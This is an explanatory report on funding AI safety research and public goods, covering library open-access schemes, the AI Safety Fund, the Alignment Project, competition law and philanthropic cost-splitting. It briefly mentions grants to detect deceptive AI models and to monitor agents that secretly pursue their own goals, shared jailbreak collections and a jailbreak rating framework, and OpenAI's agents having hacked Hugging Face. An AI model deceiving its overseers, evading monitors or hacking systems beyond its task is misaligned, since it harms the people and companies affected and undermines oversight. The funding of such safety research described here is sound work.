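The last reason depends on the other two, because even if a $1,156 contribution is a bargain compared with a subscription, a library would save more by paying nothing. A low price makes generosity easier to afford and less likely to attract an administrator's attention.

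Neylon was less willing to rely on generosity. *What's the return?* (2017) identifies two benefits that only contributors to the Open Library of Humanities received. One was recognition, since the organisation publicly thanked each new member and universities like to be seen supporting new ideas. The other was influence over how fast the library grew and which journals it took on. These benefits can be vague as long as the contributions are small.

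By then the organisation was adding members and journals while keeping its fees down. Neylon doubted that it could grow indefinitely in this way, because recognition is worth less and each vote counts for less once everyone is a member. If a scheme like this took over a large part of publishing, its fees would become a large part of library budgets, and universities would want to know exactly what they were getting. Neylon disclosed that he worked on projects with the research arm of Knowledge Unlatched, a similar scheme for books.

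Public radio in the United States shows that such a fund may need only a small share of its users to contribute. According to Anderson, about 10 percent of listeners to NPR stations donate, which he regards as a warning to publishers. The comparison with libraries is imperfect, because the stations also have other income and their listeners donate their own money.

Some free riders may have little to give. In slides from October 2025 titled *Are Smaller Academic Libraries Open Access Free Riders?*, Schlak describes large university libraries as funding most open publishing and smaller ones as mostly reading it. Schlak wants small libraries to contribute in ways that suit them, but also raises the opposite idea, that they should free ride as much as possible and spend the savings on helping their own researchers publish openly.

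### The Open Book Collective and its barriers

The Open Book Collective uses a similar approach for books. Libraries promise money for a set period to publishers of open books and to organisations that provide shared services for them.

One of its founders, Eileen Joy, had learned how hard it can be to start without such support. She gave up a tenured professorship to run a small open-access press, punctum books, and lived partly on her retirement savings. According to Joy and van Gerven Oei's *What Is Your Threshold?*, the press was founded in 2011 but began to rely mainly on library funding only in 2019. By 2023 it had published almost 400 books. They contrast it with Lever Press, which started with just over $1m from a group of college libraries and planned 90 books in five years. It had published 23 by April 2023, about eight years after its launch. Joy and van Gerven Oei run a rival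 press, so their choice of comparison isn't neutral, but it does illustrate a risk for contributors. A fund without a threshold usually doesn't refund them if it produces less than they hoped.

In *Collective funding models for open access books* (2025), Fathallah and colleagues examined why libraries do not join schemes like the Open Book Collective. They interviewed 20 people, mostly librarians, about conditions in Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Many interviewees supported open access in principle but felt torn between paying for something everyone could use and meeting their own university's needs. Readership figures helped them justify the expense but did not remove the conflict. This resembles Anderson's account of how universities decide, though it comes from people who want the funds to succeed.

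Another obstacle was that some universities had already committed most of their open-access budget to "transformative agreements", contracts with publishers that combine subscriptions with open publication for the university's own authors. This was common in countries with well-developed open-access policies, so a strong policy may leave less money for collective schemes. A separate budget for these schemes could help, but some libraries would struggle to set one up because their funders want a specific justification for each expense. Interviewees also thought that many schemes focused too much on Britain and the United States and did too little for books in languages other than English.

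Formal policies influenced decisions less than the researchers expected. Personal contacts, informal decisions and the opinions of academic staff mattered more. The study was small and came from the Open Book Collective and its university partners, so it identifies obstacles better than it shows how common they are.

Company takeovers had also made librarians less trusting. The main example was Knowledge Unlatched, which libraries had contributed to as a shared project before a company bought it. A fund for AI safety would have the same problem if a developer could later buy the organisation that held the test suites. Contributors could guard against this by agreeing in advance who would own the suites and whether anyone could sell them.

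### Knowledge Unlatched's threshold for books

Knowledge Unlatched's pilot, which Eve described in 2014, was a closer match to the threshold funds in the laboratory. Publishers including Cambridge University Press and Brill offered to make 28 books open if libraries covered the publishers' fees, which averaged $12,000 per book, or $336,000 in total. Each library would pay $1,680 if 200 joined, $1,344 if 250 joined and $1,120 if 300 joined. A public funding body in England also supplied £50,000 to match contributions from English institutions.

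Sharing the cost in this way works like the rebates in the Australian mailing experiment, because extra contributors reduce everyone's bill instead of producing a surplus. It also gives members a reason to recruit others. But once 300 libraries had joined, one that left would save $1,120, add less than $4 to each of the others' bills and still be able to read all 28 books. The threshold protected libraries from paying for a project that failed, but hardly any library's contribution determined whether the project went ahead.

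Knowledge Unlatched's pilot, which had a threshold, succeeded. The Open Library of Humanities asked each library for a similar amount, about $1,156, and attracted a growing membership without a threshold. This suggests, but only weakly, that a threshold was not essential at these prices, because the two projects differed in other ways. Knowledge Unlatched had well-known publishers and public matching money, while the Open Library of Humanities had a Mellon Foundation grant to work out its business model before it launched.

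### Price, prestige and habit

Comparing Subscribe to Open with the Open Library of Humanities is even harder, because Subscribe to Open journals are mostly established titles that libraries already budget for. The Subscribe to Open Community advises against the model for new journals or those whose subscribers change a lot from year to year. Funds without thresholds often support new journals and small presses, so they would probably find it harder to raise money even if they adopted the same rules.

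Prices vary too. In 2023 an online subscription to one of EDP's six mathematics journals cost between €241 and €1,066, and some libraries may renew mainly because the price is low and nobody questions the invoice. Publishers also change their prices when they introduce the model. The Royal Society offered libraries that signed for three years no price increase in the second and third years. If more of them renew, the cause could be the threshold, the fixed price or the reputation of the world's oldest scientific journal.

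The EMS comparison avoids most of these problems because the journals and libraries were the same for both targets, but it covers only one publisher in one year. For now, the evidence that thresholds raise more money from libraries is weaker than the evidence that libraries keep paying bills they are used to.

Crow's advice changed with the type of project. In 2013, six years before the first Subscribe to Open offers, he wrote a report on how to fund free services that researchers share, summarised in *New Report* (Price, 2013). The report covers how to get organisations to reveal how much they want a service and how to get them to pay for it voluntarily. Crow discusses tools including an explicit financial target and assurance contracts, which help contributors coordinate and bring in more of them. He also advises planners to consider how the size of the group affects its chances of success.

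Subscribe to Open has no public target. The Subscribe to Open Community explains that a target would turn each library's private decision into a collective one, and that organising so many different subscribers would cost too much. Using a target in some cases and not in others makes sense if the aim is to use whatever pressure is available. A journal can shut out libraries that don't pay, and a public target would help those libraries judge whether they could refuse to pay and still get access. A new free service has nobody to shut out, so a clear target and a promise to return the money are among the few assurances it can offer. A new open test suite for AI developers would also have nobody to shut out, and with only five contributors it would gain little from keeping its target secret.

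## Two research funds that AI developers pay into

AI developers already pay into two shared funds for safety research. In October 2023, four of them and several philanthropists started the AI Safety Fund with just over $10m. Some of the same companies later joined the Alignment Project, a £27m fund run by a British government institute. Neither fund has to raise a minimum total before it can pay for research, and neither has announced a formula for dividing the cost among contributors.

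### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a non-profit that works on the safety of the most capable AI models. The four companies paid into the AI Safety Fund, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives the total as $12m but doesn't break it down by contributor.

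At first the companies had the Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, administer the grants. For the first round, in 2024, Meridian approached researchers itself and gave $4m to 12 recipients for work such as detecting deceptive behaviour in AI models. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* promised that the results would go on a public website. The announcement also limited the fund to research on models that developers had already deployed, so a grantee could not use the money to examine a model while its developer was still deciding whether to release it.

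Meridian's second call for proposals closed in January 2025. In June, before anyone had received a grant, Meridian announced that it was shutting down. The Frontier Model Forum took over the fund and awarded just over $5.2m to 11 of more than 100 applicants in November, about ten months after the call closed. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects including monitors for AI agents that might secretly pursue goals of their own, and a comparison of how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. SCOAP3 has avoided this kind of disruption because CERN has run it throughout.

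The two rounds leave at most $2.8m of the $12m, before administrative costs. In early 2025, the Frontier Model Forum was still inviting researchers to register for future rounds. By August 2026, its *AI Safety Fund* page mentioned only "remaining funds", to be spent on narrow projects, and listed the same eight contributors as in 2024. No member has announced a further payment.

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, about seven months after the fund began, and neither is listed as a contributor. Both nevertheless gained some influence over the money when Meridian closed. The Forum manages the fund, and according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, representatives of its member companies make up the board that oversees it. Amazon and Meta therefore have seats on that board, while Tallinn and the three foundations, which contributed to the fund, have none.

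That arrangement also gives companies authority over a fund whose grantees study their models. The Forum describes its review of the second-round proposals as rigorous, but its announcement doesn't name the reviewers. A researcher hoping for another grant might hesitate to embarrass a board member's company. Meridian's independence offered some protection against this, though the companies could still have refused to give it more money.

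Members have paid more steadily for the Forum itself. Their fees fund its work, and its operating revenue rose from $2m in the 2024 financial year to $3m in 2025. In return they get some information that outsiders don't. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to tell one another about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have since exchanged safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.

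So the members keep paying for a club good but have not publicly added money to the fund whose results are mostly open to all. Olson's account of private benefits would predict this, but it is a single case, and three of the fund's four founding companies have since put money into the Alignment Project instead.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15m. The first backers included Canada's AI safety institute, two British public research funders, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several private funders joined in February 2026, and the total rose by £12m to £27m.

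OpenAI gave £5.6m ($7.5m), about a fifth of the total. The announcements don't include figures for the other companies. Some of their support may not be cash, since Amazon provides computing time, which probably costs the company less than the list price. Google and Meta are not backers, although a Google DeepMind scientist sits on the project's advisory board, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

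The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The Institute shortlisted 101, and the project funded 60, or about one application in 13. One grant went to a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives could help control advanced AI. Another went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them.

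The grants averaged about £450,000, so OpenAI's contribution could pay for about 12. OpenAI explains in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money increased the number of already-vetted projects the fund could support. Governments and others had already committed £15m, which served much the same purpose as seed money because OpenAI didn't have to wonder whether the fund would go ahead.

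OpenAI says it pays outside researchers because AI companies have no special advantage in much theoretical work, and because it wants ideas that don't all depend on today's methods. Its own staff can do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power. If the outside researchers' ideas succeed, Google and Meta will be able to use many of them too.

The February announcements promised a second round in the summer of 2026, but it did not open. By August, the UK AI Security Institute stated on the website for *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there. The 41 shortlisted teams that missed out, and anyone who had planned to revise a rejected proposal, have had no further round to enter. Free riding is an unlikely cause, since the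 list of backers had been growing, but the change shows how little researchers can rely on a fund whose contributors have made no lasting commitment.

### Who chooses, who benefits and who can leave

The Alignment Project has the more detailed rules. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that a member of the Institute's staff helps each shortlisted team improve its proposal but takes no part in judging it. A separate panel assesses the proposals, and a selection board makes the decisions.

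Funders can bypass this process. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to review applications and score them by its own criteria. OpenAI says its grant does not influence the selection, but another developer could use this rule to steer its money towards projects that suit its own products. The Alignment Project would then be closer to a set of separate grants with a shared application form.

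| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that have paid | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Other contributors | Three foundations and one individual | Governments, public research funders, philanthropies and investors |
| Who chooses the grants | Meridian at first, now the Forum | A selection board, with room for funders to apply their own criteria |
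| Who can use the results | Mostly anyone, except for some biological test suites that could help attackers | Depends on the grant |
| If less money comes in | Fewer grants | Fewer grants |
| What a developer loses by not paying | Nothing obvious | Possibly a say in which projects get money |

Researchers own whatever they produce with Alignment Project money. The project gets a free worldwide licence to use it and may pass that licence on to others, which could include developers that paid nothing. The licence doesn't oblige anyone to publish, and the Institute settles publication rules case by case. For-profit applicants can receive venture capital in exchange for a stake in the company. This brings in money that grants alone would not attract, but private investors may want some results kept confidential, and some may become private property instead of a public good.

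Both funds publish obligations for researchers, but neither has published any for contributors beyond their current contributions. The Alignment Project normally pays its researchers monthly, after they report on their progress, and if a team cannot finish its work, the funders can stop paying or ask for part of the money back. A developer that decides not to contribute again faces no comparable consequence. In the five-developer example, a developer in this position would decide each year whether to pay $10m, with no contract requiring it to.

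### Small contributions from large companies

In February 2026 the technology news site DIGIT called the Alignment Project's £27m "a rounding error" next to spending on AI development, and questioned how seriously the companies and the British government were taking it. DIGIT reported that OpenAI was close to a deal that would value it at $850bn. OpenAI's $7.5m grant is less than $9 for every $1m of that valuation.

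Revenue is a fairer comparison, since companies don't pay grants out of their valuations. OpenAI's revenue is well over $10bn a year, and even at $10bn it would take in $7.5m in less than seven hours. The AI Safety Fund's four founding companies would have paid less, at $3m each, even if they had supplied the whole $12m in equal parts, and the only payments announced date from 2023.

This doesn't prove that the companies neglect safety, because most of their safety spending goes to their own staff and computers. A developer that spends heavily on research and publishes it also contributes to a public good, without using a fund. The comparison does suggest that contributions so far have been too small to test free riding properly. A company can approve $3m because an executive likes the idea or because it looks good, much as a library can pay $1,156 to the Open Library of Humanities without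 anyone examining the bill. However, OpenAI's grant was three-quarters of the $10m that each developer would owe for the $50m test suite, so contributions of about that size are evidently possible.

### Five developers of different sizes

The earlier examples mostly assumed five developers that each valued the suite at $20m, but real developers differ more. Suppose the suite still costs $50m and is worth $100m in total, but developer A values it at $40m, B at $30m, C at $15m, D at $10m and E at $5m.

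Without a threshold, A gets back 80 cents for each dollar it contributes, and the others get less. None of them has a selfish reason to contribute, so the fund stays empty.

A $50m threshold changes this for A and B, which together value the suite at $70m. If A pays $28m and B pays $22m, both gain, and neither can withdraw without losing the suite. C, D and E then have no reason to pay, because the fund has already reached its target. The first pair of columns below shows this outcome. The others show all five paying, either equally or in proportion to what the suite is worth to each.

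| Developer | Value of suite | A and B pay: payment | A and B pay: gain | Equal shares: payment | Equal shares: gain | Proportional shares: payment | Proportional shares: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40m | $28m | $12m | $10m | $30m | $20m | $20m |
| B | $30m | $22m | $8m | $10m | $20m | $15m | $15m |
| C | $15m | $0 | $15m | $10m | $5m | $7.5m | $7.5m |
| D | $10m | $0 | $10m | $10m | $0 | $5m | $5m |
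| E | $5m | $0 | $5m | $10m | −$5m | $2.5m | $2.5m |

When only A and B pay, C does better than either of them. Olson called this "the exploitation of the great by the small". Proportional payment is also an equilibrium under the same threshold, since every payment is then needed to reach $50m. But the threshold alone gives the developers no reason to settle on proportional payment. C, D and E can wait, knowing that A and B would rather pay the whole cost than go without.

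A and B could try to prevent this by adding a rule that the fund returns all the money unless each of the five pays at least $2m. Without a minimum payment, E could satisfy the rule with one dollar. E would then have to choose between paying $2m for a suite worth $5m to it and having no suite. If E believes the fund would enforce the rule, it should pay.

But E can now block the fund. If it refuses to pay, it loses a gain of $3m, while the other four lose $47m between them. E could therefore demand that A cover E's payment, or that the suite leave out tests that E's models would fail. E may also doubt that the rule will be enforced. If E refuses, A and B still gain $20m together by dropping the rule and paying for the suite themselves, so E has good reason to expect that they will.

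A fixed formula has a similar weakness. Suppose the developers adopt the proportional shares and E refuses to pay its $2.5m. Any one of the others could cover that amount and still benefit overall. If the fund allows this, E gets the suite for free and D may also refuse to pay next time. Otherwise, the project fails for lack of $2.5m, even though it would have left the five developers $50m better off.

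If any four of the five developers had to pay, E could no longer block the fund, but A could stay out. The other four value the suite at $60m in total, so they could still afford it, and A would gain $40m instead of $20m. A better rule might require payers that account for at least 90 percent of the total value. Either D or E could then stay out, but not both, and the fund could not proceed without all of A, B and C. The developers able to block the fund would be those that lose most if it fails, and allowing one small free rider seems reasonable in return.

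All of these rules depend on knowing roughly what the suite is worth to each developer. Equal shares don't require this estimate, but E would lose $5m by paying $10m, and D would only break even. A formula based on revenue might match each developer's share more closely to the suite's value to it. It would still overcharge a company that earns a lot from AI but has little use for the suite, which would give that company a good excuse to refuse.

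A funding threshold would probably have done more harm than good for the two existing funds. If the Alignment Project had needed £27m before it could spend anything, it would have waited until February 2026, and OpenAI might not have joined a fund that had made no grants. Half as much money still pays for about half as many grants. A threshold makes more sense for something that is useless until complete, such as a secure facility for testing dangerous capabilities.

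### What competition law allows

When competing developers agree to pool money, the agreement can conflict with competition law. The main US rule, in the Sherman Act, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts normally treat agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up markets as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

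*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* argues that most joint safety work would probably be legal. Developers could test each other's models, share accident reports or build evaluation models together without much legal risk. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Paying into a fund for outside researchers seems even less legally risky, because the developers need not exchange any information about their products.

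The Forum's members have also continued to produce shared tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes one of them, a method for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. It scores a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, the range of tasks it works for, and how easy it is to find and use. The framework is public, and the Forum invited outside comments until 21 December 2026.

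Problems arise when an agreement affects what developers sell. If the five developers paid for their suite by agreeing not to undercut one another's prices, that would be price fixing, and the good purpose would not be a defence. An agreement to delay models that failed the suite would also be risky, because a court could treat it as a limit on output. Having a shared independent auditor trigger the delays might give the developers a better defence, but it would not remove the risk. A developer may still decide on its own to delay its model, and all of them may delay their models if the law requires it.

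This matters when designing a fund because contributors may be tempted to attach such promises to their money. A contract to pay for a test suite is much easier to defend than one that also specifies what happens to a model that does badly.

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some extra protection from antitrust suits. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a contract for a joint research venture. If the members notify the government, a successful plaintiff can generally recover only its actual losses instead of three times that amount. The protection does not cover agreements that divide markets or restrict the sale of products. It also excludes exchanges of information about costs, sales or prices unless the venture reasonably needs them.

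That last exclusion could complicate a contribution formula, because developers that wanted to split the cost in proportion to revenue would need some way to check one another's figures. An outside accountant could probably solve this by collecting the figures in confidence and telling each company only what it owed.

In December 2024 the US competition agencies withdrew guidelines from 2000 describing the kinds of collaboration that were very unlikely to raise competition concerns. The guidelines might not have helped the leading developers much, because one safe category covered only partners with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and another required at least three independent research efforts that could substitute for the joint one.

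Companies can ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter" stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. No leading AI developer had asked for one by November 2025, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, possibly because the department can decline to answer and leave them more exposed. Even after a favourable letter, the department could change its mind, and state governments and private companies could still sue.

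Congress could remove more of the uncertainty by passing a law. In 2015 it exempted companies that share information about cyber threats, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information or giving help to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Developers that want to exchange unpublished test results or details of unreleased models have good reason to support this exemption. It would make much less difference to the AI Safety Fund, which four competitors have been able to pay into since 2023 under the existing rules.

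## How philanthropic funders of AI safety divide the bill

Philanthropists give far more to outside AI safety research than developers have put into their two shared funds. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168m to technical safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351m in 2025. It reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it is on track for over $1bn in 2026. Such donors have no product to protect, but they still have a reason to let others pay.

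### Why donors want to go last

Lightcone Commons, a platform that helps donors coordinate, points out that donors have an incentive to let others fund a project first. If two donors want the same project and one pays for it, the other gets the project and can still spend its whole budget on things that only it cares about. Investors have the opposite incentive, because backing a good company early buys them a larger stake.

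A donor that free rides in this way usually gives the money to something else, so total giving doesn't necessarily fall. The harm is that the project has no money while each donor waits for the other to pay, and its staff may take other jobs. Lightcone Commons also thinks that donors who feel they pay more than their share become less ambitious and leave more to their relatives. That is plausible, but the platform charges a fee to solve this problem, so it has a financial interest in the claim.

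### From rankings to grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, developed a method for this called the S-Process. It relies on recommenders, whom the fund chooses to assess applications. Lightcone Commons calls them evaluators, but they assess grant proposals, not AI models.

Mowshowitz, a recommender in four of the fund's rounds, describes the method in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). Each recommender draws a curve for each project, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to spend, with each dollar going to the project where that recommender's curves show it would do the most good. They discuss the results and revise their curves until the last meeting. Funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, and these determine how much money is allocated on each one's advice.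 In at least one round, funders could also adjust the final grants. That round was expected to distribute $21.29m, including $9.62m that a related programme had recommended.

The method takes a lot of work. In 2026 the fund's recommenders had over 200 applications to consider after an initial filter. The fund expected each recommender to spend about 30 hours on the process. Mowshowitz, who has sometimes spent several times that, thought it "was clearly breaking down".

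Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, uses the same basic method and lets recommenders ignore projects outside their expertise. In the launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026), who heads the organisation that runs the platform, says funders can follow recommenders, choose projects directly or bring in their own recommenders. Funders can see nearly all the assessments and simulate where their money would go before committing any.

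### Splitting a $1m project

When several funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. Suppose one donor is giving $8m and another $2m, and both want a project that costs $1m. The larger donor's share is

$8m ÷ ($8m + $2m) × $1m = $800,000

and the smaller donor pays the other $200,000. If one donor wants to fund a project only up to a certain amount, the two split the cost up to that amount, and the keener donor pays the rest alone.

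If the larger donor pretends not to want the project, the smaller donor pays the whole $1m, provided it still thinks the project is worth half its budget. The table shows this case and some others, leaving out fees.

| What the donors report | Larger donor pays | Smaller donor pays | Larger donor has left | Smaller donor has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want the whole project | $800,000 | $200,000 | $7.2m | $1.8m |
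| Larger donor wants only the first $500,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 | $7.6m | $1.4m |
| Larger donor hides its interest | $0 | $1m | $8m | $1m |
| Smaller donor hides its interest | $1m | $0 | $7m | $2m |
| Both hide their interest | $0 | $0 | $8m | $2m |

The project gets its $1m in every case except the last. The larger donor can save four times as much by hiding its interest, but it takes more risk, because the smaller donor may be unwilling to spend half its budget on one project. If the smaller donor would pay only $500,000 on its own and the larger donor hides its interest, the project is left half funded.

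The platform's rules make this harder but don't prevent it. By default, every funder and recommender can see the recommenders' rankings. Habryka instructs recommenders to rank projects as if theirs were the only money in the round. A funder that follows a recommender's ranking therefore can't easily drop one popular project from it without others noticing. If any funder changes its budget or choices at the end, all the others can respond, so nobody gains by moving last. The round closes only when every funder approves its own final list.

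Funders then promise to send the money within two months, and Lightcone Commons permanently bars any that don't. The ban punishes broken promises but not false rankings. A funder that chooses projects directly can falsely claim that it doesn't rate the $1m project highly, and nobody can prove otherwise. Mowshowitz thinks donors can game the method somewhat, but only in ways that are obvious to the others. He credits the Survival and Flourishing Fund with shutting out people who try, and says the new platform will need to do the same. Exclusion penalizes a donor that values the shared assessments, and it is easier to enforce among a dozen funders who know one another than among hundreds.

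Donors can also lower their share honestly by putting less money into the round. If the larger donor in the example put only $2m through the platform and gave away its other $6m privately, it would pay $500,000 for the shared project instead of $800,000. A donor that stays out can wait to see which projects the round funds and then spend its money on different ones.

The platform makes it less costly to fund a project first. A funder can give a trusted person a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the project wins money in the next round, the first $10,000 of the award refills the budget. The other funders who want the project thus share a cost that the first funder would otherwise have borne alone. If the project wins nothing, the first funder normally gets nothing back.

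Funders also cover the running costs, through a fee of 5 percent on top of their grants, with discounts for large donors. Recommenders get 2 percentage points of this and the platform gets 3. For the $1m project, the fee comes to $50,000. CERN has to absorb the equivalent costs for SCOAP3 itself.

### The first round

Before the first round, Habryka expected funders to give $15m to $25m. The provisional list had $10m from Tallinn, about $5m from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, at least $5m from two anonymous donors, and about $2m each from the Long Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, which both make grants mainly on AI risk. Two individuals planned to add a combined $300,000 or so. Lightcone Commons has since decided the round's grants and published a report on them.

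Tallinn's $10m was conditional on the other donors giving $10m, which made it a kind of assurance contract. The others had offered about $14.3m. Without Moskovitz they would have offered about $9.3m, just short of the condition, so he was close to being pivotal to Tallinn's $10m, which was twice his own contribution. No other donor had offered enough to determine alone whether the condition was met. The condition may have mattered less than it appears to, since Tallinn has funded similar work for years and would probably have given much of the money away by another route.

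The list also shows how much donors' shares depend on counting only the money in the round. If Tallinn and Moskovitz were the only two donors who wanted a $1m project, Tallinn would pay about $667,000 and Moskovitz $333,000. Moskovitz has also given away over $1bn through Coefficient Giving, but none of that counts towards his share. Lightcone Commons calls its rule "good enough" but not perfect. Counting all of a donor's giving would require the donors to agree on which outside grants are relevant, which a simple rule avoids.

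Each funder decides whether to publish its grants, and each recommender decides whether to publish a ranking, so outsiders may be unable to check how donors split the cost of a particular project.

### One grant of $160m

Coefficient Giving can avoid having to divide the bill by paying all of it. In July 2026 it agreed to give up to $160m to Resolution, a non-profit set up the month before to do mathematical and experimental research on alignment. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it the organisation's biggest grant for technical AI safety. The grant is more than three times the size of the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project combined.

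According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108m is a base amount and the other $52m depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Unlike Tallinn's conditions, these concern what the recipient does. They limit what Coefficient loses if the new organisation struggles to grow, but they give other donors no reason to contribute.

The main advantage is speed. Resolution had its money confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, while applicants to the AI Safety Fund's second round waited about ten months. Coefficient Giving took 12 days to approve another grant, $10m to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute. A typical grant there now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient argues that money now is worth more than the same money in two years, because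 organisations need time to hire and plan. Waiting for other donors to agree on their shares would use up some of that time.

Because Coefficient is so large, smaller donors might reasonably expect it to provide all the funding, like the keenest participant in Varian's model. If they then fund good projects that it turns down, the result is a sensible division of labour. There should be plenty of these projects, since Coefficient expects to keep rejecting many good proposals. But a project that needs a large sum has few other options if Coefficient rejects it. Because so few people approve each grant, one person's mistake also matters more than it would among a dozen recommenders.

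Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, although Resolution hopes to attract several others once it has results. The grant includes a small budget for Resolution to fund other groups' research and the shared infrastructure it relies on, so some of Coefficient's money will reach public goods through Resolution. Those groups could also lose funding if Coefficient stopped supporting Resolution.

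### Donations that rise and fall with AI companies

Much of the money for AI safety may depend on the financial success of the companies it is meant to make safer. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports Berger's estimate that new AI wealth could add roughly $40bn a year to American philanthropy, for all causes. Berger assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public, which Anthropic did in November 2026. Stan worries about independence, because donors whose wealth depends on AI companies may end up funding the scrutiny of those companies. Coefficient, for example, funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack the AI company Hugging Face.

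A fall in share prices would be a more immediate problem. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI, as are the developers' own employees and OpenAI's foundation. He asked how likely the leading developers were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years, and one of the people he consulted would have guessed more than 10 percent. A commenter suggested that the loss might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI had stalled. That holds only if slower technical progress causes the crash, and share prices could also fall because of competition or high interest rates while models kept improving.

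Smaller donors could not make up for a large cut by Coefficient. If Coefficient reduced its AI safety spending by a fifth from its 2026 level, the field would lose about $200m a year. Lightcone Commons hopes to run a funding round every three months, and at $20m a round it would distribute $80m a year. Some of that money also comes from Tallinn and Moskovitz.

### Would developers have paid anyway?

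Even a reliable donor can waste money by paying for work that developers would have done anyway. Suppose a developer plans to spend $30m on tests that reduce its risk of lawsuits and bad publicity. It stops there because another dollar would earn more if spent on making its models more capable. If a charity then produces $10m worth of the same tests and gives them away, the developer cuts its own spending to $20m. The amount of testing stays the same, and the charity has in effect given the developer $10m to spend on capabilities. If several developers use the free tests, each saves money.

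Donations achieve most where free riding is worst, because they then pay for work the developers would not have funded themselves. In the example of five unequal developers, A and B could agree to pay for the $50m test suite. A donor that stepped in first would save them $50m and add nothing to the suite. But five equal developers with a non-threshold fund would pay nothing, so the same donation would buy a whole suite that nobody else was going to build.

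The argument also holds only if the donated work is a close substitute for the developer's own, the developer would have done that work soon enough, and the developer spends on safety only for commercial reasons. But a company may not trust outside tests enough to drop its own. Having a safety method two years earlier could matter a great deal if models are improving quickly. Some managers care about safety for its own sake and might put any savings into other safety work.

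Outside funding can also lead developers to contribute, as seed money did with the Florida households. OpenAI joined the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project after others had funded it, but this is only weak evidence because OpenAI might have spent the money on similar research anyway.

The argument is weakest for work that no developer has much commercial reason to fund. The returns from research on controlling systems far more capable than today's may be too distant or uncertain for a company to fund it. Resolution is also looking for evidence of why alignment might be hard, and a developer has little reason to pay for evidence that its next product can't be made safe. Ways to check whether countries are complying with an AI treaty would help governments more than companies, as would tests for harms to third parties, unless the law holds developers accountable for those harms. Developers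 would be unlikely to fund lobbying for stricter rules, but if philanthropists fund it, developers may spend more on lobbying against those rules.

A more pessimistic version of the argument is that donated work might weaken the pressure for larger reforms by preventing small failures. Visible failures such as the Hugging Face hack push companies and governments to take safety more seriously. This version assumes that early failures will be mild enough to recover from and that people will draw the right lessons from them. It would also count against developers' own safety work, and donors who followed it would be accepting harm now in return for a political response that may never come. Donors can more easily apply the simpler version, by asking whether a developer would soon have paid for the same work.

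## Who pays for test suites, datasets and evaluation software

A single test suite can cost far less than the $50m in the five-developer example. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $863,143 for Princeton University to develop one that measures how well AI models do AI research. One donor could pay for a suite at that price alone. Keeping a suite useful after it is built is often harder to fund.

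| | Inspect | AILuminate | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Software for running and scoring tests of AI models | A suite of more than 24,000 prompts that checks models for harmful answers | 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories |
| Who has paid | The British government | An industry consortium, with staff time from technology companies | The AI Safety Fund, then philanthropists, governments and developers |
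| Known cost | About £110,000 of work on a companion set of tests by September 2025 | Unknown | Unknown, apart from $37,000 for one follow-up study |
| Who may use it | Anyone | Anyone can see the grades | Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers |
| What stays private | Nothing in the software itself | The prompts used for grading | The questions, from everyone else |
| Who maintains it | The UK AI Security Institute | MLCommons | SecureBio |

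### Inspect and its companion tests

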